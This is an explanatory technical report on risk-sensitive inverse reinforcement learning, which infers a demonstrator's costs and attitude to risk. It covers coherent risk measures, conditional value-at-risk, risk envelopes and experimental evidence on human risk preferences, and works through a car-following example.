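# Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures

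## Inferring costs from demonstrations, and what risk adds

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the goals of a demonstrator, which can be a person or a machine, from its behavior. An algorithm called the learner observes the demonstrator and searches for a cost function that explains what it does. The cost function assigns each outcome a number that the demonstrator tries to keep low. When outcomes are uncertain, most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator minimizes the expected cost, which is the average cost weighted by probability. Risk-sensitive IRL instead allows the demonstrator to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities, and the learner tries to infer how much more, often together with the cost function.

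*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a driver who has to follow an erratic car. If the driver keeps a large gap, they may dislike being close to other cars, or they may expect the leader to brake a lot. They may also mind closeness no more than anyone else and judge the leader accurately, but give great weight to the occasional collision. A robot that has to predict this driver needs to know which explanation is right, because each implies different behavior when conditions change. For example, once they know the leader will not brake, a driver who expected braking will close the gap, but one who dislikes closeness will still hang back.

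### The standard problem

A state x describes the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the two cars. An action u is something the driver can do, such as accelerating. What happens next also depends on a disturbance w, an event outside the driver's control, such as the leader braking. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the usual framework for IRL.

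Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward (a cost with the sign reversed) and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from demonstrations, which record states and the actions taken in them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior.

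To make the search manageable, the learner usually assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of features:

C(x, u) = c·φ(x, u) = c₁φ₁(x, u) + … + c_Hφ_H(x, u)

Each feature φ measures something the demonstrator might care about, such as closeness to the leader or harshness of braking, and each weight in c gives its importance. The designer picks the features and the learner fits the weights. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) fitted weights to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its 22 features counted miles of each kind of road and turns of each kind, and the fitted weights amounted to a penalty in seconds for each. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

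Even with fixed features, the weights are not unique. A cost of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes more generally that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same demonstrations. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight doesn't change which choices are optimal, so Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, take the weights to be nonnegative and to sum to one. The remaining ambiguity matters less if the goal is only to imitate. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can come close to the demonstrator's performance without recovering the true reward. But their guarantee relies on matching average feature totals, which is enough only if the demonstrator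 cares only about averages. A demonstrator might also care about the worst moments, which can be very different for two drivers who are equally close to the leader on average.

### Noisy optimality

Real people do not pick the best action every time, so a learner that insisted on perfect optimality would often find no sensible cost function at all. The common remedy is a model in which cheaper actions are exponentially more likely:

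P(u | x) = exp(−β Q(x, u)) / Σ_u′ exp(−β Q(x, u′))

Q(x, u) is the cost of taking action u in state x, including its future consequences, and the sum runs over the available actions. The number β > 0 sets how consistent the demonstrator is. With β = 1, an action that costs 1 less than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that costs 3 less is about 20 times as likely. The choices become random as β approaches zero, and the best action gets nearly all the probability when β is large.

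The name "maximum entropy" comes from Ziebart and colleagues' derivation, which assigns probabilities to whole paths. Many distributions over paths reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals. The exponential one has the highest entropy among them, so it adds no assumptions beyond what the data require. Economists had already derived the same formula in a different way. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the economists' account is that people choose optimally but respond to private considerations that the observer cannot see, so their choices only look random.

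To fit the weights c, the learner starts with a guess, computes how a demonstrator with those weights would behave, and compares the resulting feature totals with those in the demonstrations. If the simulated driver spends more time close to the leader than the real one did, the learner raises the weight on closeness. It repeats this until the totals match. For linear features, the demonstrations also have maximum likelihood at that point.

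### Where the expectation enters

None of this yet involves an attitude to risk. That comes in with Q, because an action has a different cost under each disturbance and the formula needs a single number. For a one-off decision the standard choice is the mean:

Q(x, u) = E_w[C(x, u, w)]

For a sequence, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a recursion with the mean at every step. In terms of costs, with β = 1, it is

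Q(x, u) = C(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)], where V(x) = −log Σ_u exp(−Q(x, u))

Here x′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and V is a soft minimum over the available actions. The expectation makes the modeled demonstrator risk-neutral. A guaranteed cost of 1 and a 1% chance of a cost of 100 have the same Q, so the model gives them the same probability. Changing β does not alter this, because β controls how random the demonstrator's choices are and does not account for the spread of outcomes.

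A stripped-down version of the driving problem makes this concrete. A driver hangs back by an amount u between 0 and 1. The cost is u² if the leader drives on, because lagging behind is a nuisance, and (1 − u)² if the leader brakes, because being close is then dangerous. If the leader brakes with probability p, the expected cost is

(1 − p)u² + p(1 − u)² = (u − p)² + p(1 − p)

and its minimum lies at u = p. Behind a leader that brakes one time in ten, a risk-neutral driver hangs back by 0.1. Noise spreads the choices around that value, but 0.1 remains the most likely gap whatever β is.

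Suppose the driver keeps choosing 0.5. A learner that assumes the driver minimizes expected cost can explain this by changing the weights. If closeness under braking counts nine times as much as lagging, the best gap becomes 0.5. The learner can instead suppose that the driver believes p is 0.5, but most methods rule that out in advance. According to *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), which infers people's beliefs about how their environment works, earlier IRL work assumed that the demonstrator's beliefs match the real dynamics. The remaining explanation, which an expected-cost model can't represent, is that the driver judges each gap by its worst outcome. Such a driver minimizes the larger of u² and (1 − u)², which also gives 0.5, with the original costs and an accurate p.

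The 2008 model places the expectation differently, which affects its predictions. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi network was deterministic, so each turn had a certain outcome. For settings with chance events, they offered an approximation, which they justified by assuming that randomness has little effect on behavior. It multiplies each path's exponential weight by the probability of the chance events along it. An action's probability is then proportional to E[exp(−C)], with the mean taken after the exponential. In a choice between a certain cost of 1 and a coin toss between costs of 0 and 2, the expected costs are equal. But the certain cost gets weight e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and the toss gets (1 + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 0.57, so the formula predicts the toss 61% of the time.

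This biases the approximation toward gambling, regardless of the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Gleave and Toyer show how strong the bias can be with an agent that has two routes to a goal worth 1. One is slower but certain, and the other is a shortcut that works half the time and otherwise incurs a penalty of 100. If the agent discounts the future steeply enough, the approximation predicts that it will take the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return. The later "causal entropy" version of the model, which uses the recursion above, removes the bias and restores risk neutrality.

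*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two learners in a small simulation where simulated users compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. One learner assumed that users judge by expected value, while the other allowed them to overweight rare events and to feel losses more than gains. With risk-sensitive users, the expected-value learner kept choosing worse actions than the other, even as the data grew. With risk-neutral users it did better, because the other learner had to fit extra parameters it didn't need. Since the users were simulated, the experiment suggests how much harm the expected-value assumption does when it is wrong, but not how often it is wrong for people.

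### Curved utilities and risk measures

Expected utility theory, an older approach from economics, represents caution by transforming the cost before averaging it. The demonstrator minimizes E[h(C)], where h curves upward so that large costs count disproportionately. A risk measure leaves the costs unchanged. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) defines a risk measure as any mapping from a random cost to a real number. Cautious risk measures put extra weight on bad outcomes, while the mean is the risk-neutral case.

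For a single decision, applying a curve h to the cost hardly changes the model. The demonstrator still minimizes an expected cost, now of h(C) instead of C, which a learner with flexible enough features could fit by the usual method. (In a sequence, h applies to the total cost, which is not the same as summing h over the steps, so the step-by-step recursion fails.) Reweighting the outcomes is different because which outcome is worse depends on the action. In the following-gap example, the extra weight falls on braking for any gap below 0.5 and on driving on for any gap above it. No fixed pair of feature weights can reproduce this switch, which is also why the worst-case driver stays at 0.5 for any p strictly between 0 and 1.

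Curved utilities and coherent risk measures also behave differently as the stakes grow. Suppose a demonstrator would accept a certain cost of up to 6.2 to avoid a coin toss between costs of 0 and 10. Both the exponential curve h(C) = exp(C/10) and a risk measure that gives the worse outcome a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5 produce this limit. If the larger cost rises from 10 to 100, the limit becomes 62 under the risk measure, but under the curve the demonstrator would accept a certain cost of up to 93 to avoid the toss. As a reason not to model people with curved utilities, Singh and colleagues cite the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that slight caution over moderate costs implies absurd caution over large ones.

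Putting a risk measure ρ where the mean used to be gives the risk-sensitive choice rule, here for a single decision:

P(u | x) ∝ exp(−β ρ(C(x, u, w)))

The learner now has two unknowns, the weights c and the risk measure ρ.

### Risk and ambiguity

So far the driver has known p. Decision theorists use "risk" only when the probabilities are known, and "ambiguity" when they are not. People treat the two differently, and the standard demonstration uses two urns that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Urn 1 holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn 2 holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown mix. When a red ball pays $10 and a black one nothing, most people want to draw from Urn 1. Most still want Urn 1 when black pays instead.

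No single belief about Urn 2 fits both choices. Let q be the share of red balls a person believes Urn 2 contains. Preferring Urn 1 when red pays means that q is below one half. Preferring Urn 1 when black pays means that 1 − q is below one half, so q is above one half. The contradiction holds for any utility function that ranks $10 above nothing, because those are the only two prizes.

A set of beliefs does fit. Suppose the person thinks the share of red could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and judges each bet by the least favorable value. Urn 2 then offers a 0.3 chance of winning whichever color pays, and Urn 1 offers 0.5. Majumdar and colleagues build on this idea by modeling the demonstrator with a coherent risk measure. Coherent risk measures are defined by four axioms and range from the plain mean to the worst case. Each one equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions,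 so a single measure can represent caution about both known and unknown odds.

Driving looks more like Urn 2, because nobody tells the following driver how often the leader will brake. Singh and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator knows which maneuvers are possible and how the cars respond, but not how likely each maneuver is. An awkward consequence is that, as long as braking is the worse outcome, a driver who plans for the worst of several braking probabilities keeps the same gap as one who believes the highest of them.

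### How the field began

Majumdar, Singh, Ajay Mandlekar and Marco Pavone presented their paper at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2017. Their main test was a driving game played by ten people. They described the work as the first attempt, to their knowledge, at IRL under general, axiomatically justified risk models that cover risk and ambiguity together. Those qualifications are needed because neuroeconomists had already fitted narrower models of risk attitude to people making choices in brain scanners, and Lillian Ratliff and Eric Mazumdar had posted a related paper in March 2017. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) fixes the form of the risk measure beforehand and fits the parameters of a utility function.

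The 2018 journal extension, by Singh, Jonathan Lacotte, Majumdar and Pavone, adds a demonstrator who plans through several disturbances in a row, a proof that the single-decision method converges to correct predictions under certain conditions, a maximum likelihood method for sequences, and a more realistic driving simulator. It also distinguishes expected utility from the expected-cost model, which the 2017 paper calls "expected utility". Rawat and Rust still used the older assumption in August 2026, when they described the aim of IRL as inferring preferences from people who maximize an expected reward.

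## Coherent risk measures and conditional value-at-risk

A risk measure is any rule, reasonable or not, that turns an uncertain cost into a number. A learner that could choose any such rule could explain almost any behavior, so risk-sensitive IRL uses a smaller family. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". They were writing about finance and examined the methods that exchanges and regulators used at the time.

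Suppose there are L possible outcomes, such as the leader braking or driving on, with true probabilities p(1), …, p(L). An uncertain cost Z is a list of L numbers, one for each outcome. Each action the demonstrator can take gives a different list, and the risk measure ρ ranks the lists.

### The four axioms

The first axiom is monotonicity. If one cost is never higher than another, it can't be riskier:

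Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome ⇒ ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′)

Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that a popular risk measure, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, is not monotone. Suppose one errand always takes 10 minutes, while another takes 10 minutes nine times in ten and no time otherwise. The second errand is never slower, but its mean is 9 and its standard deviation is 3, so the mean plus one standard deviation is 12, compared with 10 for the first. The second errand scores worse because the standard deviation counts unusually short times as risk. Adding only the average overshoot above the mean, with shorter times counted as zero overshoot, gives 9.9, and that measure is coherent.

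Translation invariance concerns costs that are certain:

ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a

A toll that a driver must pay whatever happens raises the risk of every option by the same amount, so it doesn't change which option the driver chooses.

Positive homogeneity concerns scale:

ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for every λ ≥ 0

Doubling all the costs doubles the risk, and switching from minutes to seconds does not change the ranking. Curved utilities generally violate this property, as the exponential curve did in the earlier coin toss. Setting λ = 0 also gives ρ(0) = 0, so by translation invariance the risk of a guaranteed cost is the cost itself.

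The last axiom is subadditivity:

ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′)

The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, because an outcome that is bad for one may be harmless for the other. Singh and colleagues interpret this property as a preference for diversifying. Combined with positive homogeneity, the property makes ρ convex. If the cost in each outcome is a convex function of the action, as u² and (1 − u)² are, then the risk is also convex in the action, so any local minimum an algorithm finds is also a global minimum.

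Positive homogeneity is probably the easiest of the four axioms to doubt, since a person might well become more cautious as the stakes grow. Sarykalin and colleagues describe Rockafellar's broader definition, which keeps convexity but drops homogeneity. Whether people's choices obey the axioms is an empirical question.

### Value-at-risk

Finance already had a standard summary of bad outcomes, and regulators had written it into their rules. Value-at-risk is the smallest cost that the outcome exceeds with probability at most α:

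VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α}

With α = 0.05, the cost is at or below the value-at-risk at least 95% of the time. Value-at-risk satisfies the first three axioms but not subadditivity. The table gives an example with α = 0.25. A delivery robot loses 10 minutes if the elevator is out of order and 10 minutes if the front door is locked, and the two never happen on the same day. The last row gives conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean over the worst quarter of days.

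| | Probability | Elevator delay Z | Door delay Z′ | Total Z + Z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator out of order | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Door locked | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Value-at-risk | | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR | | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Each delay happens on only 20% of days, which is less than the worst 25%, so each has a value-at-risk of zero. But the robot is late for one reason or the other on 40% of days, so the total delay has a value-at-risk of 10, which is more than the sum of the two separate values.

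A more basic problem is that value-at-risk depends on where the tail starts and not on how bad the tail is. If the elevator delay were 1,000 minutes instead of 10, its value-at-risk would still be zero. Sarykalin and colleagues see some merit in this, because extreme costs are hard to estimate, and a measure that leaves them out gives more stable estimates and sometimes better results on new data. That is a reason for a bank to choose value-at-risk, but a learner in IRL has to find out which measure the demonstrator uses.

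### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR at level α is the mean cost over the worst share α of outcomes. If the cost has a continuous distribution, the definition is short:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ VaR_α(Z)]

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. With a finite number of outcomes, the worst share α may end partway through one of them, and CVaR includes only part of that outcome's probability. In the robot's case, the worst quarter of days contains all the days with a broken elevator (20%) and another 5% on which the elevator works. The CVaR of the elevator delay is therefore (0.2 × 10 + 0.05 × 0)/0.25 = 8. In an example from Sarykalin and colleagues, there are six equally likely outcomes and α = 5/12, so CVaR averages over the worst two and a half outcomes. The two worst get weight 2/5 each and the third worst gets 1/5.

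*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) shows that CVaR with the split is coherent, while a plain average of every outcome at or above the value-at-risk is not. For the elevator delay, the value-at-risk is zero, so the plain average includes every day and equals 2. The plain average is also 2 for the door delay, but it is 10 for the total delay, and a coherent measure would give at most 2 + 2.

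In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, Acerbi (2001) calls the version with the split "expected shortfall" and the plain average "conditional value-at-risk". His remark that conditional value-at-risk is not coherent in general is therefore consistent with Rockafellar and Uryasev.

The level α causes even more confusion because much of the finance literature labels CVaR by the confidence level 1 − α, so CVaR at 0.05 in this report is CVaR at 0.95 in that literature. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses both conventions within a few lines. In its first formula, α = 0.05 means the worst 5% of costs, and in a later one it means the worst 95%.

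### The minimization formula

To compute CVaR from the definition, one first has to find the value-at-risk, which can jump as the action changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around this:

CVaR_α(Z) = min_v { v + (1/α) E[max(Z − v, 0)] }

Here v is a trial threshold. Raising v by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(Z > v)/α times that amount from the second. This lowers the total as long as P(Z > v) > α, so the minimum lies at the value-at-risk. At that minimum, for a continuous cost, the second term is the average overshoot within the tail, and adding v gives the mean of the tail. For the elevator delay, v = 0 gives 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 and v = 10 gives 10, so the minimum is 8, as expected.

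The advantage is that an algorithm can minimize over the action u and the threshold v at the same time, without computing the value-at-risk first. With N sampled disturbances, the problem becomes

minimize v + (1/(αN)) Σ_k s_k subject to s_k ≥ 0 and s_k ≥ Z_k(u) − v

where Z_k(u) is the cost of action u under the kth sample and s_k measures how far that cost exceeds v. If the costs and the limits on the action are linear in u, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many samples.

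To test the method, Rockafellar and Uryasev built portfolios from large US stocks, government bonds and small-company stocks. They assumed normally distributed returns, which gave them a known answer to check against. For a normal distribution, CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (about 2.06 for α = 0.05), so among portfolios with the same expected return, the one with the lowest variance also has the lowest CVaR. For the same reason, a demonstrator choosing among normally distributed costs with equal means makes the same choices whether it minimizes variance or CVaR, so a learner cannot infer α from them.

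### Risk envelopes

Coherent risk measures have a second description, which Artzner and colleagues proved equivalent to the axioms. With finitely many outcomes, ρ is coherent exactly when there is a closed, convex set Q of probability distributions such that

ρ(Z) = max_{q ∈ Q} Σ_i q(i) Z(i)

In words, the risk of Z is its worst expected cost over the distributions in Q. The set Q is called the risk envelope.

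A maximum of this kind satisfies the axioms. Probabilities are nonnegative, so raising the costs never lowers an expectation. Adding a constant cost a adds exactly a to every expectation, because probabilities sum to one. Scaling the costs scales every expectation by the same factor. Subadditivity holds because ρ(Z + Z′) evaluates both costs under one distribution, while ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) evaluates each under its own worst distribution.

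The proof of the other direction uses the standard result from convex analysis that a positively homogeneous and subadditive function is the maximum of the linear functions that lie below it. Each of these linear functions has the form Σ_i q(i) Z(i) for some weights q, and the remaining axioms force the weights to be probabilities. If some weight q(i) were negative, the cost that is −1 in outcome i and zero elsewhere would have a positive weighted sum. But by monotonicity its risk is at most ρ(0) = 0, so the linear function would not lie below ρ. Comparing the linear function with ρ at the constant costs 1 and −1 shows that the weights sum to one.

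At one extreme, the envelope Q contains only the true distribution p, so ρ is the mean and the demonstrator is risk-neutral. At the other, Q is the whole simplex (every distribution over the L outcomes), so the maximizing distribution puts all its probability on the highest-cost outcome and ρ is the worst case. Enlarging the envelope never lowers the risk assigned to a cost, so no coherent measure exceeds the worst case.

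Coherence does not guarantee caution, however. An envelope containing a single distribution q different from p also satisfies the axioms, and it describes someone who minimizes expected cost under a mistaken belief. If q understates the probability of bad outcomes, that person is reckless. The theorem still makes the family useful for IRL. The learner doesn't have to guess a formula for the demonstrator's risk measure, because it can search for the set Q, as Singh and colleagues do.

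### The envelope of CVaR

The envelope of CVaR follows from the minimization formula. For each outcome, max(Z − v, 0) is the largest value of t(Z − v) over numbers t between 0 and 1. Writing ζ = t/α turns the expression inside the minimum into

E[ζZ] + v(1 − E[ζ]), with 0 ≤ ζ ≤ 1/α

which one then maximizes over ζ and minimizes over v. (The order doesn't matter here.) If E[ζ] were anything other than 1, a suitable v would drive the expression to minus infinity, so only a ζ with mean 1 can be the maximizer. Setting q(i) = p(i)ζ(i) gives the envelope:

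Q = {q : 0 ≤ q(i) ≤ p(i)/α for every i, and Σ_i q(i) = 1}

No distribution in this set makes an outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it really is. The worst one gives the highest-cost outcome as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. The last outcome gets only the probability that is left, which is the same split as before.

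At α = 1 the caps equal the true probabilities, so the envelope contains only p. If α is no larger than the smallest p(i), the caps have no effect and CVaR is the worst case. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) applies the same envelope to whole trajectories, with Z as the total cost of a run. Applying a one-step measure at each stage instead gives a nested risk measure, which is generally different.

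### The following-gap example

Now return to the driver who hangs back by u, at cost u² if the leader drives on and (1 − u)² if it brakes. Let the probability of braking be 0.1 and let the driver minimize CVaR with α = 0.25. The cap on braking is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The cap on driving on is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, which has no effect. The envelope therefore lets the probability of braking, q, be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the CVaR of a gap u is

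max over q from 0 to 0.4 of (1 − q)u² + q(1 − u)² = u² + q(1 − 2u)

For gaps below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2u is positive and the maximum is at q = 0.4. The CVaR is then (u − 0.4)² + 0.24, which has its minimum of 0.24 at u = 0.4. For gaps above 0.5, the maximum is at q = 0 and the CVaR is u², which is more than 0.25. So the driver chooses a gap of 0.4. The next table compares this gap with those chosen by a risk-neutral driver (0.1) and a worst-case driver (0.5).

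| Gap u | Cost if leader drives on | Cost if leader brakes | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.25 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.4 doubles the driver's average cost but more than halves the cost when the leader brakes. The best gap is 0.1/α, so it grows as α falls, until it reaches 0.5 at α = 0.2. For smaller α it stays at 0.5, where both outcomes cost the same and no risk remains.

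### Spectral risk measures

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the tail and none to anything outside it. Two actions with the same worst quarter of outcomes have the same CVaR at α = 0.25, even if one of them is much cheaper the rest of the time. Acerbi's solution is to mix CVaRs at different levels. A weighted average of coherent measures is itself coherent, because each axiom survives averaging. In terms of costs, the mixtures have the form

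ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ σ(t) F⁻¹(t) dt

where F⁻¹(t) is the t-quantile of the cost, the level that separates the cheapest share t of outcomes from the rest. The function σ is the spectrum, and it says how much weight each quantile gets. For CVaR, σ is zero up to t = 1 − α and 1/α from there on. A half-and-half mixture of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.25 has a spectrum of 0.5 over the cheapest three quarters of outcomes and 2.5 over the worst quarter.

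Acerbi proved that a measure of this form is coherent if and only if σ is nonnegative, never decreases and integrates to one. (He works with profits, so his own spectrum never increases.) He summarizes the sufficient condition by saying that a measure is coherent "if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases." Any measure that meets these conditions is a mixture of CVaRs, because σ can be built by stacking the step functions of CVaRs at different levels α. Value-at-risk is not coherent because it puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on the worse ones.

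Mixing the measures also mixes their envelopes. Ang, Sun and Yao study such operations in general in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*. In the following-gap example, the braking probability is fixed at 0.1 under the mean and ranges from 0 to 0.4 under CVaR, so it ranges from 0.05 to 0.25 under the half-and-half mixture. A driver who uses this mixture hangs back by 0.25. A driver who minimizes plain CVaR at α = 0.4 does the same, so the shape of a spectrum can be inferred from behavior only when there are more than two outcomes.

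### Law invariance

The mean, CVaR and all spectral measures depend only on how likely each cost is, not on which event causes it. Such measures are law-invariant, meaning that if Z and Z′ have the same distribution under p, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′). Acerbi studies only law-invariant measures but mentions a coherent measure that is not law-invariant. In terms of costs, it is the larger of the expected costs under two different probability distributions.

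Spectral measures are law-invariant, so they can't represent the caution about unknown odds in Ellsberg's example. If an observer assigns probability one half to red in both urns, a bet on Urn 1 and the same bet on Urn 2 have the same distribution. A law-invariant measure then has to rate them equally, although most people prefer Urn 1. The set of beliefs that explained this preference earlier is also an envelope, but the measure it defines is not law-invariant. Representing this caution was one of the reasons for using coherent measures, and neither the four axioms nor the definition that Singh and colleagues use requires law invariance.

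Law invariance implies that the envelope Q contains the true distribution p. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. Shuffling the costs among them doesn't change the distribution of the cost, so it doesn't change ρ. Therefore, if a distribution q belongs to Q, every shuffled version of q does too. The average of all these versions gives each outcome probability 1/10, which is p, and it lies in Q because Q is convex. So ρ(Z) is never below the mean, and a law-invariant coherent measure can't be risk-seeking.

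The argument applies only when outcomes can be swapped without changing the distribution of costs. If the following-gap example has only two outcomes, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, two different costs never have the same distribution, so law invariance imposes no constraint. Treating braking as one of ten equally likely outcomes restores the argument, and the envelope must then include a braking probability of 0.1. A driver who knows the true probability and uses a law-invariant coherent measure will therefore never choose a gap below 0.1. If a learner observed a gap of 0.05, it would have to attribute it to the driver's costs, a mistaken belief about the leader, or noise.

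## How well coherent risk measures describe human choices

Singh and colleagues note that the four axioms were originally meant to make risk assessments rational. Risk-sensitive IRL instead uses them to describe how a demonstrator actually decides. Singh and colleagues defend this use partly by noting that expected utility theory fails in experiments. But several other theories compete to replace it, so coherent measures need support of their own. Most of the relevant experiments use bets for money, where a gain counts as a negative cost.

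### Allais's choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way no utility curve U can explain. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) used a version with small prizes. The first choice is between a certain $5 and a lottery with a 10% chance of $25, an 89% chance of $5 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $5 and a 10% chance of $25. People typically prefer the certain $5 in the first and the 10% chance of $25 in the second. If U(0) = 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 U(5) > 0.10 U(25), and the second implies the opposite.

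A coherent measure can fit both answers. Suppose a person values each lottery halfway between its average prize and its worst prize. The certain $5 is worth $5 and the alternative about $3.48, because a 1% chance of nothing lowers the worst prize to zero. In the second choice, the worst prize is zero either way, so the 11% chance of $5 is worth about $0.28 and the 10% chance of $25 is worth $1.25. The person therefore takes the certain $5 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $25 in the second.

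It is less clear how often people answer this way. Trautmann and Wakker (2018), in *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, consider the failure of expected utility well established and cite several reviews. Harrison and Swarthout are more doubtful, citing a 1989 experiment in which Conlisk paid real money, gave each subject only one of the two choices, and found no trace of the pattern.

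### Rabin's calibration theorem

A second objection to expected utility concerns the size of the stakes. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) considers a person who, at any level of wealth, turns down a coin toss between losing $10 and gaining $11. If this person maximizes expected utility, and an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to them as they get richer, they must also turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining any amount, however large.

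The reason is that the person turns down the small bet at every level of wealth. Turning it down at wealth W means that the next $11 are worth no more than the last $10, so a dollar just above W is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as one just below it. The same is true at W + 11, W + 22 and so on, so the value of a dollar falls by at least this factor every $11. At W + 220, an extra dollar is worth at most 3/20 as much as a dollar just below W, and at W + 880 at most 1/2,000 as much.

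Adding up these values gives the result. Let one unit be the average value of the ten dollars just below W. The first $11 gained is worth at most 10 units, and each further $11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before it, so no gain is worth more than 110 units. Each $11 lost raises the value of a dollar by at least a tenth, so a loss of $100 removes at least 150 units of value.

A coherent measure avoids this conclusion. With a weight of 0.55 on the loss, a person won't risk $10 to gain $11, but they will risk $100 to gain $123.

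CVaR can also explain a related puzzle that Rabin takes from Paul Samuelson. Many people would refuse one coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $200, yet almost everyone would want a package of 100 such tosses. The package has an expected gain of $5,000 and a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Under expected utility, a person who refuses the single toss over a wide enough range of wealth must refuse the package too. Someone who minimizes CVaR at α = 0.5 refuses the single toss, because its worst half is the loss of $100, but accepts the package, because the worst half of its outcomes averages a gain of about $3,800.

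### Yaari's dual theory

Menahem Yaari's dual theory, published in 1987, attributes all caution to the weights. It's easiest to see next to a more general theory, rank-dependent utility. For a bet that pays a with probability p and a smaller amount b otherwise, the value in rank-dependent utility is

w(p) U(a) + (1 − w(p)) U(b)

where w bends the probability and U bends the amount. Expected utility keeps the probabilities straight, so w(p) = p. Yaari's theory keeps the amounts straight, so U(x) = x. Spectral measures are the pessimistic part of Yaari's theory, in which w is convex and a good outcome never gets more weight than its probability. For CVaR at α = 0.5, w(p) is zero up to p = 0.5 and 2p − 1 from there on.

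A test of Yaari's theory is therefore also a test of spectral measures. Harrison and Swarthout asked 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students to make 100 choices each between two lotteries, and paid each student for one choice picked at random. The undergraduates could win up to $70 and the MBA students up to $750. When Harrison and Swarthout fitted several theories to the choices, they found "virtually no support" for Yaari's. Almost every student fitted either expected utility or rank-dependent utility, and the majority fitted rank-dependent utility. So most of these students weighted probabilities nonlinearly, as a spectral measure requires, but they also valued money nonlinearly.

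Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, tested whether probability weighting explains why people refuse Rabin's small bet, a 50% chance to win €11 and a 50% chance to lose €10 in their version. In theory it could. If utility is linear, a person refuses the bet when w(0.5), the weight they give to a 50% chance of winning, is below 10/21 (about 0.476), and earlier studies typically found average weights below that. They offered the bet to 77 students in Rotterdam, then changed the odds to cancel each student's own weighting.

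| Choice | Average chance of winning | Took the safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Win €11 or lose €10, or decline | 50% | 88% |
| Same bet, one weighting function canceled | 63% | 74% |
| Same bet, separate weighting of gains and losses canceled | 52% | 87% |
| Receive money first, then choose whether to take the bet | 52% | 78% |
| Win €21 or nothing, or take a certain €10 | 52% | 62% |

The second row tests a spectral measure. At those odds, the win and the loss had equal weight for each student, so a student who valued amounts linearly should have accepted the bet. Three quarters still refused. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that the students minded losses about twice as much as they valued gains, and that probability weighting contributed nothing to the refusals. This result covers only one kind of bet, and they don't dispute that weighting matters elsewhere.

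### Maxmin expected utility

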